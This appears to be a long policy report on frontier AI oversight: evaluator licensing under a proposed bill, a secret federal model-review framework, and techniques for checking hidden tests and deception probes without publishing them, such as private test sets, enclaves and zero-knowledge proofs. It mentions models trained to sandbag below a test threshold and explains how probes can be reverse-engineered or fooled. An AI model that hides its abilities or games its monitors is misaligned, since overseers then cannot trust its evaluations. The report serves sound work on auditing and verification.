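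It could also let evaluators keep their own tools closed. Developers can redact their documents to protect their own trade secrets, but the clause on evaluators' reports mentions "trade secrets" and does not specify whose. A published report could therefore leave out the details of an evaluator's private probe. The Under Secretary could ask for the supporting material and order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings, though this would be useful only if the staff had the expertise to do it.

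Evaluators would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't say how to weigh a faster cure for a disease against a small chance of a disaster, so two competent evaluators could examine the same evidence and disagree. Ajeya Cotra's complaint that auditors can verify only precise claims applies here too.

The bill would protect evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over disasters involving models they had assessed. Without that protection, few organisations might accept the work, since a single claim could bankrupt a nonprofit. But the protection would also remove one reason to be careful, and the main penalty left for bad work would be losing the licence.

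The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry opposed the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as the targets. The federal rules would provide better access to original documents than California's do. But they would depend heavily on one official in the Commerce Department, and if that official rarely questioned a redaction, the states would have little power to make up for it.

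### The federal government's secret framework

The federal government already reviews some models before release, under rules it has refused to publish. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several agencies to create two things within 60 days.

The order provides for a classified set of tests of how good a model is at hacking and other cyber tasks. The head of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also provides for a voluntary framework, which it doesn't describe as classified. Under this framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that it doesn't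 authorise a compulsory licence.

Developers may not regard the framework as entirely voluntary, because the government has other ways to put pressure on them. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under its export-control powers that led to the worldwide suspension of two Claude models within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

The administration finished the framework by 1 August. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), an official told reporters that the framework wasn't classified but that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis, and sued on 1 September.

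A first batch of 132 pages revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and the index that came with it. The government had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all in full.

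| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, cited as the record of the legal basis | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

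The government claims in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. Officials can classify a document after someone has asked for it, but only under stricter conditions, so the timing could matter in court. A judge can read the seven pages in private and decide whether the government could release some of them. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's claims.

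The messages about trusted partners show how the government can come to keep a company's information secret. The government says the partners' names came from AI companies' confidential customer lists. That may be a fair reason to withhold the names, but it doesn't explain why the criteria for choosing partners should be secret.

### Does the secrecy favour large companies?

The White House showed its AI framework to a select group of technology companies in August. Smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). In September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president to publish it. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' position (Americans for Responsible Innovation,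 *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Stan (2026) made the same point in the headline *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

A company that has read the rules can prepare its documents early and plan its release date around the review, while a new competitor may not know whether its model is covered. The choice of trusted partners could matter more, because a security company with early access to a powerful model can find and fix flaws before its rivals see the model. Protect Democracy points out that excluded companies can't find out why they were excluded.

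It's harder to say how many small companies this harms. If the government reviews only the few models with the strongest hacking abilities, most small developers will never go through the process. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering models whose code isn't public. If that's right, it could explain why open-source developers weren't consulted, but the June order makes no such distinction. Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, also notes that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. Without published criteria, outsiders can't check whether it treats a company it dislikes the same way as others.

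The government's testing centre has become less open as well. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In 2025, under an earlier name, it published a detailed evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An agency close to the president may find it harder to publish results that embarrass a favoured company or support a disfavoured one.

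### Which parts of a government test need to stay secret

The government has good reasons to hide the tests themselves. A realistic hacking test might ask a model to break into a copy of software that real hospitals or power stations use, and publishing it would help attackers. Published questions could also end up in a model's training data. A developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, much as the red team in the sandbagging game trained models to hide their abilities.

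The government's critics mostly accept this. Protect Democracy says it isn't asking for the classified tests or thresholds, and the coalition's letter allows for some redactions on security grounds. The critics want to know who decides that a model is covered, what a company must provide, how the government picks trusted partners, and which law permits all this. Little of that would help someone cheat on a test, unless the seven pages also contain technical details unknown to outsiders.

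The FDA already tells manufacturers publicly what evidence it expects, while keeping much of what they submit confidential. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to apply any relevant published methods before ordering a company to suspend a dangerous model. But the part of the bill on these orders requires this only if such methods exist, so the Secretary would have more freedom by publishing none.

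Secrecy about the process also makes safety work harder. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company and its outside investigators published long reports on what had gone wrong. Protect Democracy argues that the people now working on fixes can't know whether the government tests for the same failure, or whether their fixes conflict with federal requirements they haven't seen. The government could tell them whether it tests for that failure by naming the kinds of failure it tests for, without releasing the tests.

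## Checking a secret method without publishing it

The government has good reasons to keep its hacking tests secret, as companies do for some of their detectors. Outsiders can still check some claims about this secret material using withheld test sets, supervised remote access, secure hardware and cryptographic proofs. They still have to trust someone, but not always the company making the claim.

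### Test questions that the company never sees

The simplest technique is for a third party to write test cases and use them to score the company's model or detector. The third party keeps the cases secret so that the company can't train on them.

By 2024 many developers were reporting scores on GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. That year Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labelling company, had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the private problems, and scores tended to drop further for models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text. The best models' scores hardly dropped, which suggests that the new problems weren't simply harder.

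Secrecy can also hide mistakes in the test. In 1980, students taking the PSAT, an American school exam, had to work out how many faces a solid has if you make it by gluing two particular pyramids together. The answer key listed seven. The testing company had recently begun showing students the questions and answers after the exam, following a New York disclosure law. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, used the released material to show that the right answer was five, and the company raised about 240,000 scores. The mistake would probably have gone uncorrected if the questions had stayed private.

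A third party can look for mistakes in a test's answer key without publishing the test. Suppose the key is wrong for 25 of 500 private questions. A second panel of experts that rechecks 60 questions at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 25. Finding one would be a reason to recheck the rest.

Readers have to trust the third party's competence and independence. In January 2025 Epoch AI, which runs a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath, acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, though not to a separate set that Epoch held back. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can also read the test questions as they arrive, so the questions are reliably secret only the first time they are used.

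### Running a researcher's code on the company's computers

With supervised remote access, the researcher sends code to the company instead of receiving its data or model. The company reads the code, runs it on the secret material, and returns only the results it approves.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot with the French video site Dailymotion. The pilot used software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying private data. Dailymotion put records of its videos on a secure server, including how strongly its algorithm had recommended each one. It gave researchers invented data in the same format to write and test their code. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm promoted sexually suggestive videos, and submitted their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed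 the code and let it run. The researchers never saw the records, but they found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

The pilot avoided a long legal review, but the researchers had to trust that Dailymotion had uploaded genuine and complete records. They also studied only the algorithm's past recommendations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a 2025 paper on outside evaluation of general-purpose AI, points to projects that go further, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers run experiments on the activations of large open-weight models over the internet. A company could offer the same kind of access to a closed model if it controlled which results researchers received.

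Returning a secret probe's exact scores can reveal the probe itself. A probe that computes w·x + b from 4,096 activations has 4,097 unknown numbers, counting b. A researcher who knows the activations for 4,097 suitably varied answers and gets the probe's exact score for each can solve the resulting 4,097 equations for all of them. The company could safely return the AUROC for the whole set, or the number of lies caught, but not the individual scores. However, an auditor may need those scores to see how narrowly the probe missed a lie.

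The technique also depends on the company agreeing to take part. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's deployments, the owner could refuse any question. They suggest that laws could require companies to accept important projects they would rather decline. OpenMined has also proposed ways to stop an owner from deleting records or swapping in a different model before an audit.

### Hardware that certifies what it ran

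Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area called a secure enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, which is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading it. An outsider can check the enclave through a procedure called remote attestation. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code and settings that changes if anyone alters them. The outsider sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns a report containing that number and the hash, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number proves that the report isn't an old copy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies remote attestation to software that assesses grant proposals.

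Enclaves let two parties keep secrets from each other. In a trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied biology questions. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not the questions, and the institute couldn't read the model's weights. Both had to approve the code before it ran, and the run took under two hours. The model, GPT-2 from 2019, and the questions were already public, so the trial didn't have any real secrets to protect.

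Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete procedure around enclaves.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The company loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a signed statement, together with the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
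4. Later, customers use the model in another enclave, which attaches a certificate to each reply showing that it came from the audited model.

The last step deals with a company that gets one model audited and then sells another. If the company changes a single weight, the hash no longer matches.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no access to a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs language models. They used Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to fit in memory, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The accuracy column below is for MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

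| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Four cores without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the extra cost over a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the second row, and the enclave prices come to about 48 times. Most of the cost comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave only roughly doubled the price. The team expected a version running on GPUs with built-in enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

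Large models are harder to protect. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* explains that not all AI chips fully support this kind of security. It describes a small trusted program that decrypts data and passes it to the chip, and says Anthropic will rely on its computing providers for physical security for now.

Everyone involved has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to break enclaves. In an attack called BadRAM, a tampered memory module misreports its size, which gives the attacker a second route to protected memory. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract the keys that sign attestation reports on Intel servers. On AMD servers, the attack recovered secret keys belonging to software running inside the enclave. Such attacks need physical access to the server, so they are a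 serious problem when the company under audit owns it. Putting the server in a neutral data centre would help. Repeating the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but a thief would need to break only one of the enclaves to steal the model.

An enclave's signature also doesn't show that the test is sound. If the test code contained a threshold mistake like the one in Apollo Research's deception probe, the enclave would still sign the incorrect score.

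### Committing to a secret with a hash

A company doesn't need special hardware to prove that it hasn't changed a secret. Suppose its detector scores answers from 0 to 9, with a secret threshold of 7. The company runs the character "7" through SHA-256, a standard hash function, and publishes the 64-character result, which begins 7902699b. If it later claims that the threshold was always 8, anyone can hash "8", get a result that begins 2c624232, and see that the two don't match. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

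This version doesn't keep the secret, because an outsider can hash all ten digits and see which one matches. The company therefore adds a long random string, r, and publishes

C = SHA-256(threshold, r)

With a 128-bit r, an outsider would have to try around 2^128 strings, far more than any computer could. The published value C is a "commitment", which works like a sealed envelope. The company can include the detector's weights and the target model in the same commitment.

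Commitments also help when a company might tailor its behaviour to an audit. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the company commits to a database, and the auditor retrieves entries from it without revealing which ones. For example, a lender that doesn't know which 200 decisions the auditor checked can't keep those the same while changing the others.

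To open a commitment, the company has to reveal the data it committed to. That is fine for a threshold it no longer uses, but not for the weights of a detector it still uses.

### Proving a result without opening the commitment

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. For example, a company could prove that "the model in commitment C produced this answer to this prompt". The company generates the proof from the committed weights and the public input, and anyone can check the resulting file.

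The checker doesn't repeat the whole calculation, because random spot checks can expose a mistake anywhere in it. Rūsiņš Freivalds described a simple example in the 1970s. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, gives C. Redoing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. Instead, the checker picks a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and tests whether

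A(Br) = Cr

This check takes about three million multiplications. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong C has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Modern proof systems extend the idea by turning the whole calculation into equations between polynomials, which they test at random points. They derive the random choices from a hash of the proof so far, so the company can't pick convenient ones. They also mix in more random numbers to hide the weights.

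Language models normally use rounded decimals, and the last digits can depend on the hardware. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so the company has to convert the model to whole numbers first, which changes it slightly. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) found that the whole-number version of one model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. An auditor would therefore want a detector tested on the version the proof covers.

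### FlashProve and the falling cost of proofs

Until recently, proofs were too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and another, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds for one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

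Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the system lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company and its academic partners tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. A single H100 GPU then proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

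*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster at its best, when it proves 24 requests together. For a single request, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a speed of 17 tokens per second, which is still about 900 times faster than the earlier proof.

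The next table compares published results. The teams used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so small gaps between their results mean little. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is mainly about proving how a company trained a model, but it also reports the resources needed to prove a pass through a model.

| System | Model size | Amount proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass | 803 seconds |
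| *zkLLMPoT* | 0.125 to 13 billion | 512 tokens | 16 to 131 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 17 billion active | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | About 225 seconds |

Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends it for open-weight models. But it checks every token of a reply, the random choices between possible tokens, and where the reply stops. FlashProve hides the weights but by default checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete.

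Other teams try to cover more of what companies do in practice. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) aims to prove the whole process of generating a reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves a company's normal software unchanged, including its random sampling, but took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

FlashProve's users have to trust both the mathematics and the software. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's main security properties and to write a slow reference checker. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean proof and the working program match. Someone has to compare them by hand, which outsiders can do because the code is open.

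Proving a reply still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it. A company could reduce this by proving only a random sample. If it proved one request in 1,000, its GPU use would rise by 7 to 9%. If the company secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, and an auditor afterwards chose 300 requests at random and demanded complete proofs for them, the chance of missing every substitution would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

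Sampling parts of a single calculation takes even less computation but gives weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks a few paths through the network and verifies a result in 12 milliseconds, though its proofs reveal the weights along those paths. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random selection of layers in models of up to 70 billion parameters. If a company tampered with one of 80 layers, an auditor who checked five would miss it 94% of the time.

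For safety audits, the most immediate use is to confirm that the model on sale is the one evaluators tested. According to the report on *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running is technically tractable and commercially useful. So far, FlashProve's published tests are on Meta's model, not on Claude.

### A detector committed in advance

Suppose a company wants to prove that its secret probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones.

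First, it publishes a commitment to the target model M, the probe's weights w and constant b, the threshold t and a random string r:

C = SHA-256(M, w, b, t, r)

An independent tester then collects 300 lies and 3,000 honest answers from the model, labels them, and reveals them to the company. The rule for turning token scores into one score per answer is public from the start. The company runs the probe and announces that it flagged 285 of the lies and 30 of the honest answers. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

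There exist M, w, b, t and r that produce the commitment C and for which w·x + b is greater than t on exactly 285 of the lies and 30 of the honest answers, where x is the activations of M on each answer.

Anyone can check the proof without seeing the probe or the model. The released version of FlashProve proves which model produced a token, so someone would have to extend it to cover probe scores. This would add little computation, since a weighted sum is trivial next to running the model. If the model were the size of Llama 4 Maverick and each answer took a full 1,024-token request, one H100 would need about eight and a half hours to generate the proofs for all 3,300 answers. The proofs would fill about 62 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take nearly 16 hours. These requirements are reasonable for an important safety claim.

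The commitment rules out several kinds of cheating. If the probe had caught only 270 lies, the company couldn't have lowered the threshold afterwards to catch more, because a new threshold wouldn't match C. It also couldn't have switched to a better variant of the probe or to a version of the model that is easier to read. The tester doesn't have to hide the prompts while collecting answers, because the company has already fixed everything it might want to adjust.

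The company could still commit to 20 probes and mention only the best one, which is selective reporting. To prevent this, the company would have to enter every commitment in a public log before the test and publish a score for each. The tester also needs new questions for the next version.

The proof shows only how often the probe's flags agreed with the tester's labels, not that the probe detects deception. It would be just as valid if a third of the "lies" were honest mistakes, or if the probe responded to something other than lying. Suppose the tester got the lies by asking for elaborate cover stories, and nearly all of them were longer than the honest answers. A probe that measured only length could catch 285 of the 300 lies, and the company could prove it, perhaps without knowing what its probe had learned. The tester could expose this probe by including short lies and long honest answers,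 but would first have to think of length as a possible explanation.
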